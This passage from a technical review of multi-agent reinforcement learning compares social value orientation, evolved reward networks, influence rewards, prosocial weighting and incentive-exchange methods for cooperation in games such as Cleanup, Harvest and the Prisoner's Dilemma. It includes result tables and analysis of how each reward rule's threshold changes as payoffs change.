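The main test across games used the penalty formula. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random from the same population for each episode. In each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations with average angles from 15° to 75° and standard deviations between about 6° and 11°. The table shows the group's average total reward per episode after training, and an equality score that reaches 1 when all agents earn the same.

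| Population | HarvestPatch: reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
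| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

High angles helped in both games, which is evidence of reward-rule transfer in a loose sense. However, the best orientation and weight in HarvestPatch were not the best in Cleanup. Uniformly altruistic populations earned the most in HarvestPatch, but in Cleanup they earned less than a third as much as mixed populations averaging 75°. The researchers also tuned the weight $w$ separately for each game, using uniform populations of 20 altruists, and settled on 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup.

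Agents with a target of 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup, even though people with that angle are classified as prosocial. The formula may be partly responsible, since a group that leaves the river dirty and earns nothing is no further from an equal split than a prosperous group. McKee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The paper attributes the success of the mixed populations to diversity, but its table doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The best mixed populations had an average angle of 75°, and no uniform population was tested at that angle. The two kinds can be compared directly only at 45°, where mixed populations earned about 100 points more in HarvestPatch, with a standard deviation of 236, and both kinds failed in Cleanup. Among mixed populations with high average angles, a wider spread of angles helped the median agent slightly in HarvestPatch, but the effect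 in Cleanup was not statistically significant. Much of the advantage in Cleanup could therefore come from using agents a little less altruistic than those at 90°.

Counts of cooperative behavior support the rule itself more clearly. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, both with a mean angle of 75°, and watched 100 episodes. The same kind of preference led to different cooperative behavior in each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles ate fewer endangered apples and kept farther from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and were more willing to start cleaning while apples were still in view.

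### Lazy agents and unequal rewards

The uniformly altruistic populations earned high total rewards, but the rewards were very unequal. In HarvestPatch their equality score was 0.29, compared with 0.90 for selfish populations. Every agent in an altruistic group prefers that the others earn more than it does, and these preferences can't all be met at once. Most of the agents came to support the group and earned little, while a few specialized in collecting the resulting apples, against their own preferences.

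McKee and colleagues treat this as a form of the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent stops learning its task and relies on a reward that others produce. The name is a little misleading here, because the agents that have stopped learning to earn apples for themselves may be the ones doing all the cleaning. Wei and colleagues saw something similar with only two agents in Cleanup. Making the agents more altruistic helped up to a point, but at the most extreme setting both work sharing and reward equality collapsed.

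Specialization is a problem for transfer because a specialist's usefulness depends on its partners. An agent that always cleans is useful among harvesters but redundant among other cleaners. McKee and colleagues note that such agents kept the same role even when the group's makeup changed radically between episodes.

To estimate how general the individual policies were, the researchers compared the return of the median agent in each population, which stays low if a few agents take most of the reward. The median was about 1.8 times as high in mixed populations as in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 3.4 times as high in Cleanup. This is at best indirect evidence of generality, because the agents were still playing the game they had trained in, with members of their own population. The comparison also pools all the uniform populations, including the selfish ones, so it reflects differences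 in orientation angle as well as the effect of mixing.

### Training against partners with different orientations

A more direct test is to freeze an agent and give it partners from outside its training population. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) reports this test in four games, three of which are spatial versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these three, two players walk around collecting green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, their payoffs depend on the proportions of green and red tokens each holds.

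The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players and incentives similar to those in Chicken. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it. A blue one gives nothing to the eater and splits 0.75 points among the other players. Eating blue and green mushrooms helps more mushrooms grow, so a group that eats only red ones eventually runs out.

The researchers first trained partners with the linear formula. The two-player games used agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and the mushroom game also included one at 90°. In all four games, agents with higher angles behaved more cooperatively. This is clearer evidence of reward-rule transfer than the results from HarvestPatch and Cleanup, because the same angles produced a similar range of behavior under different incentives. Within each game, agents trained without SVO behaved much alike.

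Madhushani and colleagues then froze these partners and trained a new agent, with no SVO of its own, to earn as much as possible when playing with them. They tested this agent, without further training, with ready-made partners from Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of games. In the two-player games, the test partners included unconditional cooperators and defectors and several that reciprocated, for example by playing tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move). The table gives average scores, scaled so that in each test the best of the compared agents gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

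| Game | T | R | P | S | Trained with SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | – | – | – | – | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with SVO partners gave a clear advantage only in the Stag Hunt, and a lead of just 0.02. With three training runs per method and no error ranges for the scores, that difference could be noise. The change in behavior is more convincing. Selfish partners always defected in the Stag Hunt, so an agent trained with them learned to defect against everyone. An agent trained with SVO partners had met both cooperators and defectors, and it tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, including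 when it met strangers.

In Chicken, training with SVO partners also produced an agent that adjusted to its partner, but in the opposite direction. It tended to give way to defectors and exploit cooperators, the most profitable response under those payoffs. Its score suffered because most test partners leaned toward defection, and it did worse than rival agents with partners that cooperated about 40% of the time. It did better than those rivals against unconditional cooperators, so a different mix of test partners could have reversed the ranking.

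The method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The SVO partners had each learned to cooperate or defect regardless of what the other player did, and defecting earns more against both types, so the new agent learned to defect against everyone. Against a tit-for-tat partner, this earns less over repeated interactions, since steady cooperation earns 3 each time and steady defection earns 5 once and then 1 each time. The agent had never trained with a partner against which cooperating earned more. In a game with greed, varied partners can therefore teach conditional cooperation only if some of them respond to how the agent behaves.

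In Externality Mushrooms, variety in partners' skill seemed to matter more than variety in their orientation. Madhushani and colleagues also trained agents with fictitious co-play, which adds earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. This raised the score to 0.764 with SVO partners and to 0.846 with selfish ones. Later experiments used SVO as one source of diversity and also varied the map.

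### Predicting others' rewards instead of observing them

Both SVO formulas use the other agents' rewards. A trained agent acts only on what it observes, so a frozen policy can run in an environment where those rewards are hidden. Transferring the reward rule is harder because the designer needs the rewards to train new agents there. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call self-referenced preferences, which use the same kind of estimates as their modified version of inequity aversion.

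Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates replace the other agents' true rewards in the SVO term. Each agent also stores its own past rewards and keeps training the model on them, because an agent that only cleaned would otherwise lose the ability to predict the reward for eating an apple. The method removes the need to share rewards, but agents must still see one another's observations and actions during training.

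Mohamed and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. They either added the SVO term to the reward the agent learns from or left the reward alone and changed the policy update, which determines how strongly training reinforces each action. The table gives average total reward per episode over eight training runs, with settings tuned for each game.

| Game and group size | Selfish agents | SVO, true rewards | SVO, predictions in the reward | SVO, predictions in the policy update |
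|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 5 agents | −0.3 | 14.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Cleanup, 5 agents | 248 | 1,405 | 1,357 | 1,205 |
| Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | 744 | 280 | 213 |

When agents observed one another's true rewards, those with a social value orientation outperformed selfish learners in all three games, including Harvest, where inequity aversion had failed. In Cleanup, predicted rewards worked nearly as well as true ones. The agents also shared the proceeds more evenly when the predictions entered through the policy update. The poorest agent then earned 84 points, compared with 5 when agents observed true rewards. The poorest agent earned nothing when the predictions were added to the reward instead, so the more even split came from how the agents used the predictions.

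In Escape Room, an agent gets 10 points for reaching the open door. An agent that has never received this reward can't use its model to recognize it when another agent gets it. When agents counted the reward that others could soon expect, the group's total rose to about half the optimum of 17.

In Harvest, predictions gave little or no benefit. The researchers attribute this to the reward model there relying on image features learned for a different purpose, and to the 50-point fines dominating its training. Even the modest 280 is doubtful evidence of cooperation, because a control with the angle set to 0°, which only rescales the agent's own reward and ignores everyone else's, earned 302.

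Agents using predictions did better with a simpler preference, which adds the others' average outcome to the agent's objective without giving extra weight to the agent's own. With this preference in the policy update, agents earned 15.7 in Escape Room, 1,286 in Cleanup and 416 in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues argue that SVO is weaker there because it also increases the weight on the agent's own outcome, which limits how much the others' outcomes can count. After retuning, new agents with the simpler preference that could see only a 15 × 15 window collected about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, nearly as many as with the full map.

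In one test, the researchers trained new groups in a version of Cleanup where two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple instead of 1, without retuning the settings they had chosen for equal values. Each agent predicted the others' rewards using its own value for an apple, so its predictions were now wrong for some of them. The SVO groups using predictions still earned about as much as those observing true rewards, and their poorest agent did better, with 121 points against 16. But even agents that could see the difference in value didn't act on it, and in every group the two high earners ate about as many apples as the rest. The change was therefore too mild to show whether wrong predictions would mislead agents in a game where cooperating well depends on knowing what others value.

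## Evolved social rewards and rewards for influencing others

Designers who use inequity aversion or SVO choose an agent's motive in advance and retune its strength for each game. Two other approaches do not specify fairness or altruism by hand. One evolves a small neural network that turns the players' rewards into an intrinsic reward, and the other rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. Both raised group rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, but the researchers trained new agents in each game and never moved a reward or a policy from one game to the other. The evolved networks are therefore evidence that the method transfers, and the influence results are evidence that the reward rule transfers when its settings are retuned.

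### Learning within a lifetime and selection across lifetimes

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, gave each agent a policy network, which chooses actions, and a reward network, which computes an intrinsic reward. Agent $i$ learns from

$$r_i = r_i^E + \mathbf{v}^\top \max\left(0,\ \mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right).$$

Here $r_i^E$ is the game's own reward and $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists the smoothed recent rewards of all five players, with the agent's own first. The reward network has two hidden units, so $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ contain 14 numbers in total. Depending on their values, an agent may gain or lose intrinsic reward when others do well.

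Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of the combined reward while the 14 numbers stay fixed. On a slower timescale, an evolutionary algorithm replaces networks that have scored badly over many episodes with copies of those that have scored well, and occasionally shifts one of the numbers by 0.1. Networks get a trial period of 4 million steps before selection begins.

Whether evolved reward networks encourage cooperation depends heavily on how they are scored. If each agent had its own reward network and selection favored the networks of high-earning agents, a network that encouraged cleaning in Cleanup would lose to one that let its agent eat apples while others cleaned. Wang and colleagues therefore give all five players in an episode the same reward network and score it on the group's total reward. A network that encourages free riding then encourages it in every player,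 which lowers the group's reward and so the network's score. Selection among policy networks still depends on each agent's own reward.

The researchers also keep the two kinds of network in separate populations and pair them at random. A reward network then has to work with many policies and can't survive just because it was paired with a skilled one. This protects against overfitting to particular policies, but the reward networks can still overfit to the game, since all the policies play the same one.

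Selecting for cooperation in this way differs from training for it, because the group's total reward only affects which reward networks get copied and never enters any agent's learning signal. The agents learn to pursue whatever the surviving networks reward. In the game used for selection, this coincided with a high group total, but in another game it might not.

### Random and assortative matching

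Wang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which agents from a population of 50 play together. Random matching draws five agents with equal probability. Assortative matching ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those of similar rank, so cooperators mostly play with each other. The table shows total rewards for the different combinations.

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
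|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | High | High |
| Random | Shared by the group | High | High |

Without a reward network, agents in Harvest collected about as many apples as they would have by eating as fast as they could. Assortative matching helped only when agents also had reward networks. Shared reward networks with random matching did as well as that combination, and about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

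Assortative matching is also harder to carry to a new game, because it needs a measure of cooperativeness for that game. In Cleanup, the researchers counted the steps an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, they used how far an agent's return fell below the group's average, which would also rank an agent as cooperative if it was simply bad at harvesting. A shared reward network doesn't need such a measure, but it does need every player's reward.

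In another variant, the reward network received estimates of each player's future rewards instead of their recent rewards. With a shared network, this still worked better than having no reward network, but results were generally worse and less stable than with recent rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward network is of little use until the agents have learned to make good estimates. Estimated future rewards did help the inequity-averse agents of Mohamed and colleagues in Cleanup, so their usefulness seems to depend on the rest of the method.

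### Different networks for different games

The best reward networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights in $\mathbf{v}$ evolved to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that agents needed only a simple motive, that of finding it rewarding when other agents earn rewards. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Such a network can, for example, reward an agent when the group's recent earnings are moderate and penalize it when they are too high. The researchers suggest that agents in Harvest needed something more complex to keep them from overexploiting the apples.

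This fits the earlier finding that guilt suits Cleanup and envy suits Harvest, but it doesn't prove that each game needs its own network. Selection only required a network to work in the game at hand. The Harvest network might also have worked in Cleanup, but nobody tested it there.

The networks also evolved under unusually favorable conditions, because every agent in an episode had the same network. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent with an evolved motive encounters unfamiliar, selfish agents.

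### What selection favors

Selection on a group's total reward doesn't ensure that everyone benefits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, equality was very high in Harvest with shared networks that used recent rewards, but generally lower in Cleanup, even when the group earned a lot.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can matter. A coding agent repeatedly revised the prompts, feedback and helper code that a second language model used to write a program for playing Cleanup or Gathering. It kept the revisions that improved a chosen measure of group welfare. In Cleanup, every run added an explicit fairness mechanism when the measure was the worst-off player's return, usually by having the players take turns cleaning, but none did when it was total reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, using the worst-off player's return instead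 of total reward raised equality from 0.55 to 0.98 and lowered total reward by only 1%.

Gallego ran the search separately for each game, so this too is method transfer. A single program controls all the players, so no player can learn to defect for its own benefit. As Gallego points out, this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem.

Cooperation can also evolve without any score for the group. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), thousands of agents evolve continuously in a large grid world with regrowing resources and come to feed their kin. The only kin-specific mechanism is the agents' ability to tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) instead proposes writing genetic relatedness into the reward and training agents on it. One agent could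 then cooperate with two others that are hostile to each other. In both cases, cooperation depends on who the partner is, so a test with unrelated partners would test a different behavior.

### Rewarding an agent for its influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing others, a motive that doesn't depend on other agents' rewards. Agent $k$ learns from $\alpha e_k + \beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is the game's reward, $c_k$ measures the agent's influence on the others, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights (unrelated to the envy and guilt coefficients).

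Influence is a counterfactual quantity. It depends on how another agent $j$ would have behaved if $k$ had acted differently in the same situation. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the probabilities of $j$'s possible actions, given what $k$ actually did.
2. Find the same probabilities for other actions that $k$ could have taken, and average them according to how likely $k$ was to take each action.
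3. Measure how far the first set of probabilities is from the average.

In symbols,

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\, p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\, p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j) \right].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose that $k$ is equally likely to move or stay, and that $j$ heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if $k$ moves and 0.1 if $k$ stays. The average probability that $j$ heads for the orchard is then 0.5, and $k$ receives an influence reward of about 0.37 for moving. If $j$ ignored $k$, the reward would be zero.

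Jaques and colleagues tested three versions with groups of five agents. In the basic version, the calculation uses the other agents' actual policies, and influencers can affect only agents that don't receive the influence reward. In the second, agents send one another messages and are rewarded for messages that change what the listener does. In the third, each agent learns its own model of how the others will act, so agents can train independently. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

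| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions outperformed selfish agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The version with a model of others was the best of the three in Cleanup and the worst in Harvest.

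The best settings differed between the games too. Jaques and colleagues searched for them in each game and reported results over five random seeds. In the version with a model of others, the influence weight $\beta$ was 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. The basic version worked best with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. Heemskerk's (2020) master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a related reward that combined curiosity with empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. It used PPO in the same two games without tuning the settings, and found no conclusive evidence that the intrinsic reward changed the outcome.

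In one Cleanup run, the sole influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. Agents at the river could therefore tell from its movements whether apples had grown where they couldn't see. This shows how influence can help a group coordinate.

The Harvest totals need more caution, because having one fewer harvester inflates the group's total, as tagging did in the experiments by Perolat and colleagues. Jaques and colleagues therefore discarded any run in which one agent had failed to learn to collect apples. Agents with the influence reward still did best when the researchers multiplied each total by a measure of equality.

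### Why influence need not be benevolent

The influence formula does not distinguish helping from hindering. An agent that blocks a path or threatens others with fines also changes what they do. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative, and that whether it leads to cooperation may depend on the environment and the balance between the two rewards.

In the simplest demonstration, one agent is trapped in a box, and the other can either open it or eat from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of episodes. Freeing the other agent gave it many more ways to respond, so the action that increased influence also helped the other agent. The influencer gave up almost nothing by opening the box, because the apples couldn't run out. If it could instead lock up a rival for scarce apples, the game's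 own reward might favor using influence to harm the rival.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer because the listener learns how to act from the game's reward alone, so it should ignore messages that don't help it. In their experiments, agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But a listener may do better by heeding a credible threat than by ignoring it, and still be worse off than if nobody had threatened it. The argument also relies on repeated interaction, in which a liar loses its influence over time. A listener with frozen weights may be unable to learn that a new partner's messages are unreliable.

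Research on empowerment gives clearer examples of harm. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, reports that when several agents each maximize their own empowerment, all of them gain control in some scenarios, while in others one can gain it only at another's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments.

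Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used the same measure to build a hostile video-game opponent, which acts to reduce the player's empowerment. The opponent remained effectively hostile when they changed the levels, the rules and its available actions, without any change to its decision rule. A general-purpose social motive can therefore carry over well to new environments without producing cooperation.

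One remedy is to reward influence only when it benefits the group. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how an agent's action changes its teammates' situation several steps later, then multiplies this effect by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team's prospects have improved. The method outperformed earlier ones in several team games, but those games mostly gave all teammates a common reward. In a social dilemma, a designer would have to decide whose prospects count, and would probably need the agents' individual rewards, which Jaques and colleagues did without.

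### The missing transfer experiments

Researchers could easily test whether an evolved reward network carries over to a new game by freezing one that evolved in Cleanup and using it to train new policies in Harvest. They would compare these agents with selfish ones and with agents using a network evolved in Harvest, then repeat the test from Harvest to Cleanup. The network would need no redesign because it takes only the five players' rewards as input. More ambitiously, researchers could evolve one network across several games and test it in a game not used for selection. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode already includes a step that draws the environment from a distribution, but they report results only for networks evolved in a single game.

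Research on single agents gives some reason to expect learned rewards to carry over to new environments. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) learned reward functions over many agent lifetimes in small grid worlds. The rewards remained useful to new kinds of agents and when the environment's dynamics changed, whereas transferred policies did not generalize well. The researchers explain that a reward captures what to achieve and leaves a new agent to learn how.

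*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) comes closer to the missing test. Metoyer searched for an intrinsic reward on two puzzle tasks, froze it and trained new agents with it on a third. It beat all three registered alternatives, but only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, while all 20 did with a hand-designed reward that used task-specific events. Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with a new action that let them collect the intrinsic reward directly. Their average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%. A social version of the test should also include opportunities that were absent during selection, such as a new way to exploit other players.

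The formula for the influence reward is already fixed, so the test would keep the settings chosen in Cleanup and use them to train new agents in Harvest. The test should also include a game in which the easiest way to influence others is to harm them. Neither experiment would test policy transfer, which would also require freezing the trained agents.

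## Prosocial rewards when the payoffs change

Inequity aversion, social value orientation and influence rewards usually needed a different setting in each game. A simpler reward, which counts part of the partner's reward as the agent's own, has worked with one setting in several games, but agents in those games had nothing to gain from exploiting a cooperator. In games where they do gain from it, the weight an agent must give its partner's reward depends on the ratios between the payoffs, but not on their overall size. Other rewards fail if every payoff is multiplied by ten.

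### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what a designer who controls only one of two learning agents can achieve. They made that agent prosocial by training it on

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward and $R_j$ its partner's. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it weighs both rewards equally.

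In their Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together earn $h$ each, and a player who hunts alone earns only $g$. Foraging pays $c$ if the partner hunts and $m$ if the partner forages, with $h > c \ge m > g$. Hunting together and foraging together are both stable, since neither player gains by switching alone. Which one a pair learns depends on how likely each player thinks the other is to hunt. A player hunts if that probability exceeds

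$$p^* = \frac{(m-g)-\alpha(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}.$$

Suppose $h = 2$, $c = m = 1$ and $g = -2$. A selfish player hunts only if it is more than 75% sure that its partner will hunt, but for a prosocial player with $\alpha = 0.5$ the threshold is 37.5%. Between those two levels of confidence, the prosocial player hunts and the selfish one forages. A selfish partner who sees the prosocial player hunt more often becomes more confident and may start hunting too, so the prosocial player can end up earning more itself.

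Peysakhovich and Lerer confirmed this with learning agents in the matrix game, where one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although neither guaranteed success. They then trained new pairs from scratch in three games on a 5 × 5 grid:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, plants are worth 1 point. Two agents who step on the stag together earn 5 each, but an agent who does so alone loses points.
- In Harvest (not the commons game of that name), a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to both agents.
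- In Escalation, the agents earn a point for each step they take together along a marked path. If one leaves the path, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak.

They also adapted the Atari game Pong so that both players earned points for keeping the ball in play. In all four games, prosocial pairs coordinated on the better outcome more often than selfish pairs. Every prosocial agent had $\alpha = 0.5$, so the reward rule transferred between games without retuning. Most of the experiments with social value orientation lacked this kind of transfer.

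A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. If one agent in Harvest waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait as well. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually meets the stag alone and learns to stay away, even if it is prosocial. The success of prosocial rewards therefore depends on what agents experience while exploring.

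The effect of prosocial rewards also depends on how many partners an agent has. With five players on a star-shaped network, making only the central player prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five were connected to one another, a single prosocial player had little effect. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort by any player determines the group's success, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

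### Why the same agent is exploitable in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Unlike a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma gives a selfish partner a reason to take advantage of a prosocial agent.

With payoffs of $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, an agent that adds its partner's reward to its own always cooperates. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 6 and defecting gives 5. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 2. A selfish partner learns to defect and earns 5 per round, while the prosocial agent earns nothing. Further training doesn't help, because the agent is already maximizing the reward its designers gave it.

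Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this exploitation. They add that even in a Stag Hunt, a selfish agent does better if its partner is too slow to learn to hunt.

### How much an agent must care

Let the agent maximize its own reward plus $\lambda$ times its partner's. (In the earlier formula, $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so equal weights mean $\lambda = 1$.) Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3 + 3\lambda$ and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if $\lambda > 2/3$. Against a defector, it compares $5\lambda$ with $1 + \lambda$ and cooperates if $\lambda > 1/4$. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where $T + S$ exceeds $2P$, as it does here, the agent always cooperates if

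$$\lambda > \max\left\{\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{P-S}{T-P}\right\}.$$

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/3, and raising $T$ to 5.5 increases it to 5/6. An agent with $\lambda = 0.75$ would therefore learn to cooperate under the original payoffs but to exploit cooperators under the new ones. A policy frozen before the change would keep cooperating, because its weights would no longer update.

The threshold is a ratio of payoff differences, so it stays at 2/3 when all four payoffs are multiplied by ten or the same constant is added to each. The same is true of the linear formula for social value orientation, because $\lambda$ is the tangent of its angle. The threshold angle is about 34° in the original game and 40° after the rise in $T$.

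The angle-penalty formula of McKee and colleagues behaves differently because its penalty does not grow with the payoffs. With a target of 45°, mutual cooperation gives both agents 3 and no penalty. Exploiting a cooperator gives rewards of 5 and 0, an angle $\pi/4$ radians (45°) from the target. The agent therefore cooperates with a cooperator only if $5 - w\pi/4 < 3$, which requires a penalty weight $w$ above about 2.55. If the payoffs are ten times as large, the temptation grows from 2 points to 20 but the angle stays the same, so $w$ must exceed about 25.5.

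The agent still defects against a defector, however large $w$ is, because mutual defection gives equal rewards of 1, while being exploited gives 0 and a penalty. The formula thus turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as guilt does in the inequity-aversion formula. The table compares the smallest setting at which each rule makes an agent cooperate with a cooperator.

| Rule | T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 | T raised to 5.5 | All payoffs × 10 | 10 added to all payoffs | Cooperates with a defector too? |
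|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on partner's reward, λ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |
| Guilt, β | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | no |
| SVO angle penalty at 45°, w | 2.55 | 3.18 | 25.5 | 10.1 | no |

These figures apply to a single-move game, so they cannot be compared directly with the weights McKee and colleagues used in games played over many steps.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) express the same threshold as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep, giving the rest to the others, with cooperating still at least as good as defecting. This share is 3/4 in their Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in their Chicken and Stag Hunt, and they prove that scaling or shifting the payoffs doesn't change it. Unlike a prosocial reward, this exchange of rewards also changes what the partner earns from defecting, so it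 protects a cooperator from exploitation as long as both players are bound to the agreement.

The number of players affects the threshold. When Willis and colleagues added a third player to their Prisoner's Dilemma and divided the benefit of each cooperative act between the other two, the threshold fell from 3/4 to 3/5. Group size also affects selfish learners. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a version of Harvest while gradually adding players. The agents maintained good harvests in all five runs with two to four players, but stripped the apples with five to seven. Each agent still gained the full value of an apple it picked but bore a smaller part of the damage.

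### Incentives that agents give each other

Another way to avoid exploitation is to let agents reward or penalize their partners. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which each agent has an ordinary policy and a second network that gives other agents extra rewards for their actions. The recipients learn from the game's reward plus these extra rewards and then play again. The giving agent calculates how its extra rewards changed the recipients' learning, and adjusts those rewards to increase its own reward from the game, minus a penalty for giving them.

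LIO agents came close to the best possible group reward in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Escape Room and a small two-player version of Cleanup, where one agent harvested and rewarded the other for cleaning. But the agents' motive is still selfish. When one played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself.

Yang and colleagues set the maximum payment at 3 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, so that payments could exceed what a player loses by cooperating. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are $T = 0$, $R = -1$, $P = -2$ and $S = -3$, so a player loses 1 point by cooperating, whatever its partner does. If all payoffs were five times as large, it would lose 5 points, more than the maximum payment.

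Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE) uses a fixed reward, called a token, instead of a learned one. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends each neighbor a token worth $x$ points. The neighbor adds the token to its own reward and checks whether it is now doing at least as well as expected. If so, it sends back $x$ points, and if not, a penalty of $x$ points. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that MATE produced more cooperation than earlier methods of this kind in three social dilemmas.

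In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators then earn $R + 2x$ each, a defector facing a cooperator earns $T - x$, and the exploited cooperator earns $S + x$. Mutual defection still pays $P$. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting in every case if

$$x \ge \max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the usual token of 1 is just enough to remove the dilemma. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0, the token would have to be 10. If it stayed at 1, a player would get 49 points for exploiting a cooperator and 32 for cooperating with one, so the dilemma would remain.

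Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) found in *MEDIATE* that a token of 1 also fails when payoffs shrink, although the inequality suggests it should be more than enough. They divided all rewards by ten in two-player Coins and measured how often agents took coins of their own color. Ordinary learners did so 50% of the time, which means they ignored color. MATE and LIO both reached 69%.

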